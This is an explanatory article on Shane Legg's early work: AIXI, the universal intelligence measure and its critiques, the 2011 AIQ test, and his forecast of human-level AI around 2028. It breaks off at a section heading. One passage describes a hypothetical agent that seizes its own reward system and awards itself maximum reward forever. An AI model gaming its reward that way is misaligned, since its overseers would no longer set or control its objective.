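# Shane Legg's early writing on machine intelligence, 2005 to 2011: universal intelligence, the 2028 forecast and extinction risk

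## Legg's work before DeepMind and the theory behind it

Shane Legg is a machine learning researcher from New Zealand. In November 2010 he founded the London AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014, and Legg is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. In his early writing, from 2005 to 2011, Legg developed a mathematical definition of machine intelligence with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, predicted that human-level AI would arrive around 2028, and warned that such AI could wipe out humanity. The definition builds directly on a theory of ideal agents that Hutter began in the late 1990s.

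### From Auckland to London

Legg's master's thesis at the University of Auckland, *Solomonoff Induction*, was about the method of prediction that Hutter later built on. The university issued the thesis as a technical report in 1997. Legg then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, and returned to academia in 2003, according to the speaker's biography in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence* (2010).

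Legg wrote his doctorate at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence near Lugano in Switzerland. The University of Lugano accepted his dissertation, *Machine Super Intelligence*, on 17 June 2008. It won him the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After a postdoc in finance at Lugano, mentioned in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Hassabis. He was there by October 2009, when he gave a public talk for the UK Transhumanist Association. The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence* outlines the talk, from the definition of intelligence to whether building a super intelligent machine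 is a good idea.

In these years he also kept a blog, the Vetta Project, on his website vetta.org, where he wrote more loosely than in his thesis. In *Funding safe AGI* (2009), he proposed an organisation that would back several AGI teams, as a venture capital firm backs start-ups, and drop the ones that made no progress. He also posted yearly updates of his forecast, such as *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*.

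Two much-cited texts date from after Legg co-founded DeepMind. His interview about the risks of AI appeared on the web forum LessWrong on 17 June 2011, when the company was seven months old, and his last yearly forecast post appeared on 31 December 2011, when it was thirteen months old.

### An agent playing for reward

Hutter's theory describes every task as a repeated exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing at its goal.

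Legg illustrates this with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A player who knows this guesses "one" in every round and wins half of them. If the coins are biased enough, another guess does better.

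The same scheme covers playing chess, landing an aeroplane and writing a novel, because it does not specify how the agent and the environment work internally. However, "as much reward as possible" is ambiguous. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every round with one that averages 0.1 for 90 rounds while it explores and then earns 1 in every round. The first leads by 50 to 19 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how heavily one discounts later rewards, and in the usual account of Hutter's agent, the designer chooses the discount.

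### Predicting with every program at once

Now suppose the player does not know what kind of coins these are, and assigns a prior probability of one third to each of three hypotheses: both coins have two heads, both have two tails, or both are fair. Over two rounds, all four tosses come up heads. This result is certain with double-headed coins, has probability 1/16 with fair coins, and is impossible with double-tailed coins. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new data, then gives 16/17 to the double-headed coins and 1/17 to the fair ones.

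The weakness is that somebody chose the three hypotheses and gave them equal priors. In the 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to include every hypothesis and assign the priors, combining two old maxims. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the data, and William of Ockham held that the simplest of them is the most likely. For example, most people asked to continue 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits those four numbers but gives 33 next, and people discount it because it is complicated.

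Solomonoff made "complicated" exact by counting the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program prints the digit 1 for ever; by Legg's estimate a program that prints the digits of π is at least ten times as long. Each hypothesis gets the prior weight 2^-K. That is roughly the chance of hitting on its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and it halves with every bit added. The probability of some data *x* is then a weighted sum over all hypotheses ν:

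$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

ν(*x*) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to the data. The sum includes every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can compute, and some others whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. "Always heads" and "four heads, then tails for ever" fit the four heads equally well. The second needs a longer program, since it has to contain the number four and an extra instruction. If it is ten bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the first's weight and keeps that disadvantage until a tail turns up.

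Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor learns fast. Let μ be the true source of the data, and let *S_t* be the expected squared gap at step *t* between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true one. If μ is computable, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The errors over an infinite sequence therefore add up to a finite total, at most about 0.35 for each bit in the shortest description of the source. The proof relies on the fact that the true source is one of the terms in the sum, so the mixture always gives the data at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that the true source gives them.

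The method has two weaknesses. First, K depends on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure program lengths. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object, but there is no guarantee that this number is small. Second, no program can compute K in general. An object may have a very short program that runs for so long that nobody can tell whether it will ever finish. In an encyclopedia article on this kind of probability, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) call its incomputability the main drawback.

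### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. In the coin game that is nearly enough, since the guess has no effect on how the coins fall. A chess player's moves, on the other hand, change what the opponent does next, and most goals are like chess in this respect. Hutter started from an agent that knows its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. He then replaced the known environment with Solomonoff's mixture, taken this time over all computable environments. He named the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes a simplified version of it in one line:

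$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* for the present round, *m* for the last one, and *U* for the reference machine. The line is easiest to read from the right:

1. Take a complete history of the game, the real past plus one imagined future. Find every program *q* that would produce its observations and rewards in response to its actions, and give each the weight 2 to the minus its length.
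2. Multiply the total weight by the reward still to come in that history.
3. Work back from the last round to the present one. Add up over everything the environment might return, and at each of the agent's own turns keep only the best action.
4. Take the action that comes out on top for the present round.

Learning needs no separate mechanism, because a program that contradicts what has already happened drops out of the sum. If only the three coin hypotheses are considered, the same reasoning after two rounds of double heads gives the guess "two" an expected reward of about 0.96 and the guess "one" about 0.03.

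The first of Hutter's two main results about AIXI is that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Legg acknowledges that this is a modest result, because many agents may have the property and it would hold even if every general agent usually performed badly.

The second result concerns learning in the long run. In some environments, no agent can reliably learn to do well. Legg borrows an example from Hutter in which the agent must open one of two unmarked doors, with plentiful reward behind one, none ever behind the other, and no way back. An agent that knows the environment opens the right door, but a general agent has to guess. Hutter therefore considered classes of environments in which some agent eventually performs as well as one that knew the environment from the start. He proved that, for any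 such class, a version of AIXI whose mixture contains only the environments in that class eventually performs as well too. This restriction on the mixture is why Hutter credits the property to "a variant". Legg states the result more loosely in his abstract, without the restriction, as the claim that universal agents become optimal wherever a general agent can.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about speed, and no general one is possible. Suppose one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward each time the agent presses it. Ten bits are enough to identify that button, but an agent without a hint will press about 500 wrong ones on average before finding it. In pure prediction, the bound on the error grows in proportion to K, but when the agent must act, the number of mistakes can double with each extra bit.

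Nobody can run AIXI, because its weights depend on program lengths and halting behaviour that no algorithm can determine in general. Even with the weights, the search through possible futures grows exponentially with the number of rounds it looks ahead. The Università della Svizzera italiana's notice of Legg's defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), puts the word "perfect" in quotation marks because the agent would need infinite computing power. When Legg wrote, the best working approximation played games small enough to fit in a two-by-two table, looking eight rounds ahead. By 2012 Hutter could point to a program, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules beforehand. In 2008 Legg thought the theory had so far served mainly as a tool for thinking about very intelligent machines.

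### Who wrote what in the thesis

Legg wrote the whole text of the dissertation, but much of it reworks earlier papers, several of which he co-wrote. In the preface, he explains who contributed what to each chapter.

| Chapter | Matter | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions and tests of intelligence | Legg's own survey, which he had published in papers with Hutter in 2007 |
| 2 | Solomonoff induction and AIXI | Mostly new text by Legg; the theory is Solomonoff's and Hutter's |
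| 3 | Environments in which AIXI can become optimal | A 2004 report with Hutter; the classification and its proofs are Legg's |
| 4 | The measure of universal intelligence | Papers with Hutter, 2005 to 2007; Legg claims the specific formulation |
| 5 | Limits of computable agents | Two papers by Legg alone, 2006 |
| 6 | A new learning rule | A 2007 paper with Hutter, from Hutter's unpublished notes |
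| 7 | The future of machine intelligence | Legg alone, not published before |

Chapter 5 contains the results that are most clearly Legg's own. He showed that no computable predictor can be both as simple as AIXI, which is a short but incomputable formula, and nearly as powerful. A program able to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n*, so very general predictors must be complicated. He also proved that, beyond a certain level of complexity, such predictors exist but no proof within a given set of axioms can show that a particular program is one. He puts that level on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and axioms. He concluded that the search for very general algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

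Chapter 6 derives a form of temporal difference learning, a standard way of estimating future reward from experience, that calculates its own learning rate at each step instead of using one set by hand. It outperformed the standard method in several of Legg's tests.

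## The formal definition of universal intelligence

Before writing an equation, Legg and Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, which they listed in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). These include "the capacity to acquire capacity" and "what is measured by intelligence tests". Three features recurred: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combined these features into an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They did not mention learning and understanding because an agent would need both to succeed in so many environments.

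*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places that sentence among the definitions closest to a consensus among researchers. The equation that Legg and Hutter built on it is much more contested.

### From the sentence to the equation

The full derivation is in Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, and Legg reworked it as chapter 4 of his thesis.

Legg and Hutter first considered how to give an agent a goal. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that one, and stating the goal in words would exclude every agent that cannot follow language. A dog, for example, cannot understand an explanation of a task, but it can be trained with treats. Legg and Hutter therefore made the goal to collect reward and let the environment determine what earns it, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal.

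Next they needed one number for success over time. The usual method is to discount, which means multiplying rewards by a factor such as 0.95 for every round of delay. An agent with that factor looks only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. Every choice of factor would also give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter therefore dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward, over the whole endless game, never exceeds 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply the expected total:

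$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,] \;\le\; 1$$

Some of these environments pay early and others late, so the measure covers both patience and haste without an adjustable setting.

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" of environments to be every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. A wider class would contain environments with no finite description, which nobody could run as a test, and most of them would have no structure to learn. The environments they allowed can still involve chance, since a program can state that a fair coin has probability one half of landing heads even though it can't predict the tosses. Some critics said that the universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter replied that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, and argued that even if one were, a computable approximation would remain accurate across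 a huge range of situations.

There are infinitely many such environments, and equal weights for all of them would add up to infinity. Some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter weighted them as Solomonoff had weighted hypotheses, by 2^-K(μ), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ. This gives the universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

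$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

E is the set of allowed environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score when adapted to capped rewards, because the measure grew out of a ranking that Hutter had designed around AIXI.

Legg and Hutter use a game to explain why their definition gives more weight to simple environments. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player says yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive by "dumb luck". The intelligent player still made the better choice given the information available. An environment in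 which the pattern continues has a shorter program than one with an exception in round thirteen, so it has more weight in the sum, and the intelligent player scores higher over all environments.

The measure weights each world by its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. For example, a world could have intricate relations between actions and observations but always give the maximum reward. Its program would be long, yet an agent that did nothing would succeed perfectly. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight by the complexity of the world because Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, concerns which world one is probably in, not how hard it is to do well there. In his thesis, Legg grants that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution "may have some merit".

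### Deep Blue and the program that predicts zeros

An example with only two environments shows how steeply the weights fall as complexity rises. The shortest program for world A is 3 bits long, which gives A a weight of 1/8. The shortest program for world B is 20 bits long, which gives B a weight of about one millionth. A weak learner that collects a tenth of the reward in A and nothing in B scores about 13,000 times higher than a specialist that collects all of the reward in B and nothing in A.

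| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A takes 3 bits and B takes 20 | Score if A takes 20 bits and B takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.000000095 |
| Perfect specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.00000095 | 0.125 |

With the first pair of program lengths, the weak learner beats the perfect specialist by a factor of about 13,000.

In his thesis, Legg compared Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a program that can learn only to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…. Deep Blue gets the lower score because it cannot predict sequences at all, and these two have very short programs, while chess has a longer one. Legg admitted that this result is counterintuitive, but argued that the measure conflicts with intuition only in artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He also concluded that AI researchers had, on this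 measure, gone backwards by building ever more specialised systems.

The ranking looks more natural for agents with more even abilities. Legg and Hutter put an agent that acts at random near the bottom, and above it one that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. The second agent fails in a game that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", because it does not take its own last action into account. An agent with a longer memory succeeds. Both of them fail on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down in the next round earns eight times as much as resting. Only an agent that plans two rounds ahead climbs on purpose. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would rank, but they suspected that the brain, being specialised for the human senses, might not do especially well against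 some learning algorithms.

The last column of the table shows that all such rankings depend on the reference machine on which K counts bits, which the definition does not specify. A machine with the rules of world B built in could describe B in 3 bits and need 20 for A, and the specialist would then win by a factor of more than a million. The fixed limit on how far a change of machine can shift K is reassuring when comparing very long programs, but here a shift of only 17 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 131,072.

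### Objections to a score nobody can compute

At conferences, some people told Legg and Hutter that the definition was obviously wrong. Either Legg or Hutter chased one of these critics out of the building and down the street, begging for an explanation. Other critics raised more specific objections.

The most obvious objection is that no program can compute K, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, and that a test can come later. They compare their definition with that of randomness, in which an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If "random" meant only "passes these tests", somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all, and the definition would be worthless. Legg and Hutter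 argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then keep improving the tests.

The comparison with randomness answers the objection that Υ is incomputable, but it makes Υ look less arbitrary than it is. The choice of reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, while it has no effect on which infinite sequences are random.

### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple. In his thesis, Legg added a suggestion from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to let an agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next, so that it can adapt to whatever machine the testers chose.

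Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how bad the dependence can get. They use a slightly different version of the measure, with discounting and a somewhat larger class of environments. A universal prior, in their terms, gives every environment in the class some positive weight, with a total of at most 1. Each prior yields its own version of AIXI and its own version of Υ. For any positive number ε, however small, they prove the following:

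- Given any version of Υ, some version of AIXI scores less than ε above the lowest possible score.
- Given any version of AIXI, there is a version of Υ on which it scores at most ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- Given any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a version of Υ on which it scores within ε of the best.

The proof of the second result uses an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI takes, and 1 forever if it is any other. This environment gets 1 − ε of the total weight, and the rest is divided as before. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is a valid universal prior, and AIXI loses nearly everything on its first move.

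The other two results rely on what the paper calls a dogmatic prior. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a prescribed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected return stays above ε, so it never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the first of Hutter's two optimality results does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

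Leike and Hutter themselves say that the machines behind these priors should count as unnatural, but the translations between such a machine and an ordinary one can be short. With ε at one thousandth, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can imitate an ordinary machine with at most 10 extra bits. The number of bits an ordinary machine needs to imitate that one depends on how long a description the prescribed policy needs, and "do nothing" needs a short one. A rule that admits only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine would still leave the choice of standard to be justified. Markus Müller's attempt to single out natural machines mathematically also failed. So Υ gives a definite order only after somebody has picked a machine, and the theory gives no reason to pick one over another.

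### Occam's razor as a weighting

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people differ enormously in what they mean by it. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, with particles making up galaxies and molecules making up mammals. They accept simplicity as a practical concern when comparing how much computation algorithms need, but not as evidence of what the world is like.

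The charge of vagueness is only partly right, because K defines simplicity exactly once the machine is fixed, although the free choice of machine leaves some vagueness. Their other point is harder to answer, because Legg and Hutter support Occam's razor mainly by observing that people consider it rational and that intelligence tests reward it, such as in number-sequence questions. This is evidence about what people call intelligent. It may be enough to justify a definition, but it does not show that an agent with a high score would do well in the real world.

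The weights also matter in a dispute with the researcher Bruce Edmonds, who had argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats any other when one averages equally over all problems. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that they do not average equally, so their reply is only as strong as the case for their weights.

Without weighting environments, decision theorists can still discard any option that another option matches in every environment and beats in at least one. They then choose among the rest by some reasonable rule, and Dominitz and Manski stress that no single rule is best. Over all computable environments, however, the first step discards nothing, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Ranking agents across all those environments therefore requires a further principle. Occam's razor is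 a candidate, but no proof supports it.

### Reward as the only goal

Some critics say that the agent in the definition is a powerful optimiser and not an intelligence, because it can only pursue rewards from its environment, whereas a person can decide to become a scientist or a rock star. In his thesis, Legg answers that human choices may also serve fixed biological drives, such as the drive for status, though he calls this controversial and does not defend it. He also thinks it is probably a good thing if people, rather than the machine, set its main objective.

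Legg accepts that putting reward in the environment is a simplification. Rewards do not come from the universe, and a person's pain arises inside the person. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent must not control that system, because its best strategy would then be to give itself the maximum reward forever. Legg compares this to a human taking the "perfect" drug.

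Υ also depends only on behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" how an agent works, as long as it succeeds in many environments. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in such a table, because discounting makes the later moves count for almost nothing. Someone who is sure that a table cannot be intelligent therefore has to reject the definition, and further theorems about Υ will not settle that disagreement.

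### The 2011 test

Legg turned to building a test after co-founding DeepMind. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which avoids computing the Kolmogorov complexity K by sampling programs at random. In a suitable programming language, picking random symbols until an end marker appears always produces a valid program. A program of ℓ bits then appears with probability 2^-ℓ. Because short programs are already sampled more often, no weights need to be calculated, and an agent's unweighted average reward estimates its score.

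The language they chose, BF, has only eight instructions. They added one that writes a random symbol, and they threw out any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a round. Rewards ran from −100 to 100. Each program ran twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that random behaviour scores zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. MC-AIXI, which is much slower, faced fewer. In episodes of 100,000 rounds the agents finished in this order:

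| Place | Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI: learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | As Q(λ), but sets its own learning rate, following the rule in chapter 6 of Legg's thesis |
| 3 | Q(λ) | As Q(0), but also passes credit back to earlier actions |
| 4 | Q(0) | Learns how much each action is worth after each observation |
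| 5 | Freq | Prefers the action with the best average reward and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random, for a score of 0 |

This is the order the researchers expected. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The order of the other agents did not change. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per move consistently raised its score. Letting it model more of its history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight.

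Legg and Veness call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure. Their results stayed much the same when they varied the number of symbols from 2 to 20 and swapped the order of reward and observation. But these were all variants of BF, so they acknowledge that the experiment is a single data point on the question. They say a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists. If one wanted a complex reference machine, they thought the best choice would be one that resembles the real world.

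### Uses and changes since 2025

Legg and Hutter still build on the idea. Both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that treats human-level AI and superintelligence as stages on one continuum of machine intelligence. The report takes the continuum's endpoint from the theory of AIXI, but it describes superintelligence only intuitively, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), by other researchers, derives the universal intelligence measure as one facet of a general ability to produce new examples of a concept.

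José Hernández-Orallo has made the most direct attempt to repair the weak points. In 1998 he co-designed the C-test, in which people or machines continue letter sequences of measured complexity. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) replaces K with Leonid Levin's measure, which is computable because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Legg and Hutter had suggested the same substitute in 2007. He uses a language model as the reference machine. A "program" is then a phrase in ordinary language, and its length is the number of bits the model needs to encode that phrase after seeing the start of the sequence. For example, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a short program for a list that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia.

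He gave the test to twelve language models. The estimated difficulty of an item correlated at −0.79 with how well the models did on it. He could also certify items well beyond the strongest model's ability, over a range of about 190 bits. The difficulties are upper bounds, since finding the shortest phrase is still intractable in general.

The new test deals with the arbitrary choice of machine by choosing one deliberately, but that choice builds in human culture, and Legg and Hutter had wanted a measure free of any particular culture or species. As in the older C-test, the examinee only continues sequences and never acts on an environment. Legg and Hutter criticised this feature of the C-test in 2007, writing that to succeed in the real world one has to be "more than an insightful spectator".

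## The forecast of human-level AI around 2028

In 1999, Legg first made a forecast, separate from his definition of intelligence, of when machines might match people. He went on to publish several versions of the forecast, which later accounts often conflate.

| Date | Legg's forecast of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| From 1999 | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, expected value 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
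| June 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | Log-normal distribution with mean 2028 and mode 2025 |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 for "minimal AGI", with "full AGI" three to six years later |

The 2009 figures come from his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, and the June 2011 figures from the LessWrong interview. Of the early statements, only the interview gives a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2023, TIME quoted that figure and added that Legg had yet to change his mind. He told the magazine that he had made the prediction more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2009, however, he wrote that he had been predicting 2025 until then, and arrived at 2028 when he first tried to put numbers on his beliefs. He wrote that he had not become more pessimistic, but that the probability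 he gave to the years from 2030 to 2040 raised the average.

### Mode, median and mean

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. The mode is the most likely single year, where the curve peaks. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all the years, weighted by their probabilities. The three coincide in a symmetrical curve. A log-normal curve rises fairly quickly to its peak, then falls slowly through a long tail of later years. This tail makes the median later than the mode, and the mean later still.

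A mean of 2028 is therefore not the same as a 50% chance by 2028. Legg's posts do not say when his curve starts, but suppose it starts at the beginning of 2010, just after the first of them. The mean is then 18 years away and the mode 15. A log-normal curve has two parameters, *m* and *s*, which must satisfy

$$e^{\,m+s^2/2}=18, \qquad e^{\,m-s^2}=15$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *s* ≈ 0.35. The median, *e^m*, is then about 16.9 years, or about 2027, and the chance reaches 90% in 2036. Starting the curve in 2012 instead moves both dates by less than half a year. The 2010 curve also puts about 89% of the probability between the start of 2018 and the end of 2036, which closely matches the 90% range in the 2009 post.

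In the June 2011 interview, Legg gave a wide forecast, with the 90% point at 2050, but in December he went back to his narrower one. His three figures from the interview fit a different log-normal curve almost exactly, with the same start and a median of 2028, but with a mode of about 2022 and a mean of about 2032. Both forecasts set aside wars and other catastrophes, so these conditions do not explain the difference.

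A forecast also changes as years pass without AGI, because the probability it gave to those years has to move to later ones. The next table applies this to the narrower curve, with two columns because "by 2028" can mean before that year begins or before it ends.

| If AGI has not arrived by | Chance before the start of 2028 | Chance before the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2010 | 57% | 63% |
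| End of 2023 | 39% | 48% |
| End of 2025 | 24% | 34% |
| End of 2026 | 13% | 25% |

On this curve, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the 50% point moves to the middle of 2031. Legg's "50% by 2028" in December 2025 was therefore well above the probability his old curve implied by then, about twice as high on the first reading of the phrase. His number stayed the same because he had grown more confident since 2011, which may be reasonable given how much AI had improved.

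### Brains, chips and three routes to AGI

In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg argues only that nobody can rule out super intelligent machines, and that even a small chance is reason enough to prepare. He gives no date for their arrival.

Legg first argued that the human brain is unlikely to be the best possible thinking machine. The brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. Axons, the nerve fibres that connect brain cells, carry signals at speeds of up to 75 metres per second and frequencies of a few hundred hertz. Legg compared them with microchip wires, which were about 20 times thinner and carried signals 4 million times faster, at 20 million times the frequency. He granted that the comparison was open to dispute, but found it hard to believe that nobody could improve on axons by at least a few orders of magnitude.

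He then estimated how much computing power the brain has. The human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^16 operations per second. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest computer in 2008, ran at 10^15, and engineers were already designing machines for 10^16. If the estimate for the brain was 100 times too low, Legg thought a fast enough computer would be ten years away. He called the estimate crude and noted that molecular neuroscientists tended to think the true figure was much higher.

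Legg described three ways in which people might build such a machine:

- **Theory.** Researchers could find an efficient, scaled-down version of AIXI, or make a breakthrough with another method such as neural networks. Legg thought it impossible to predict when this might happen.
- **Brain simulation.** A working simulation needs faithful copies of the brain's basic units and their connections, but not a full understanding of what they do together. The neocortex, which handles perception, language and planning, has almost the same six-layer structure throughout. When experimenters rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that the visual and auditory regions swapped inputs, each region learned to process what it received. Legg took this as a sign that one learning mechanism may be at work everywhere in the neocortex. An IBM group had already simulated 8 million neurons with 50 billion synapses,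 at a seventh of real speed.
- **Artificial evolution.** A computer could breed programs and keep those that score best on a test derived from universal intelligence, starting with trivial patterns and adding harder tasks. Legg thought computing power might be the biggest obstacle.

In the 2009 post, Legg plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and concluded that hardware was unlikely to hold AGI back much longer. He thought the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. Leading experts told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. It does so largely by temporal difference learning, the method he had worked on in his thesis. He considered the cortex the hard part and did not expect neuroscience to explain it within five years. He guessed that machine learning would solve this problem first, and that within ten years it would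 produce generative models powerful enough to perform the cortex's function in an AGI. Generative models learn to reproduce the patterns in their data.

The forecast thus depends on both the measurable growth of computing power and a discovery about algorithms that Legg could not measure. Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, objected to arguing directly from Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, to AGI, because this means predicting insight as if it were routine work. Legg avoided this by treating the algorithms as a separate problem, but he acknowledged that his estimate of ten years to solve it was a guess.

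### Shulman's objection to the narrow range

In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, challenged the 90% range. He doubted that most people with similar ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would make similar predictions. If they would not, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window.

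Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted there was probably some selection bias in whom he asked. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, a field Legg thought unlikely to help AGI much. When Shulman asked, Legg said he had not had much exposure to it.

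This does not answer the objection, because Legg counted as experts mainly the people who shared his approach. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that the approach was right. Outside that group, opinion was far more sceptical. In one survey, 26 contributors to a project backed by the US National Science Foundation gave a median date of 2085 for AI equivalent to the human brain.

Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural networks, both once thought his prediction "pretty crazy". In 2023 both said they expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. That counts in favour of Legg's central date, but it does not settle Shulman's complaint, which was about the width of the range, and the range runs until 2036.

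### Exaflops, a proto-AGI and games

Legg made some smaller predictions along the way, and most of these are easier to check.

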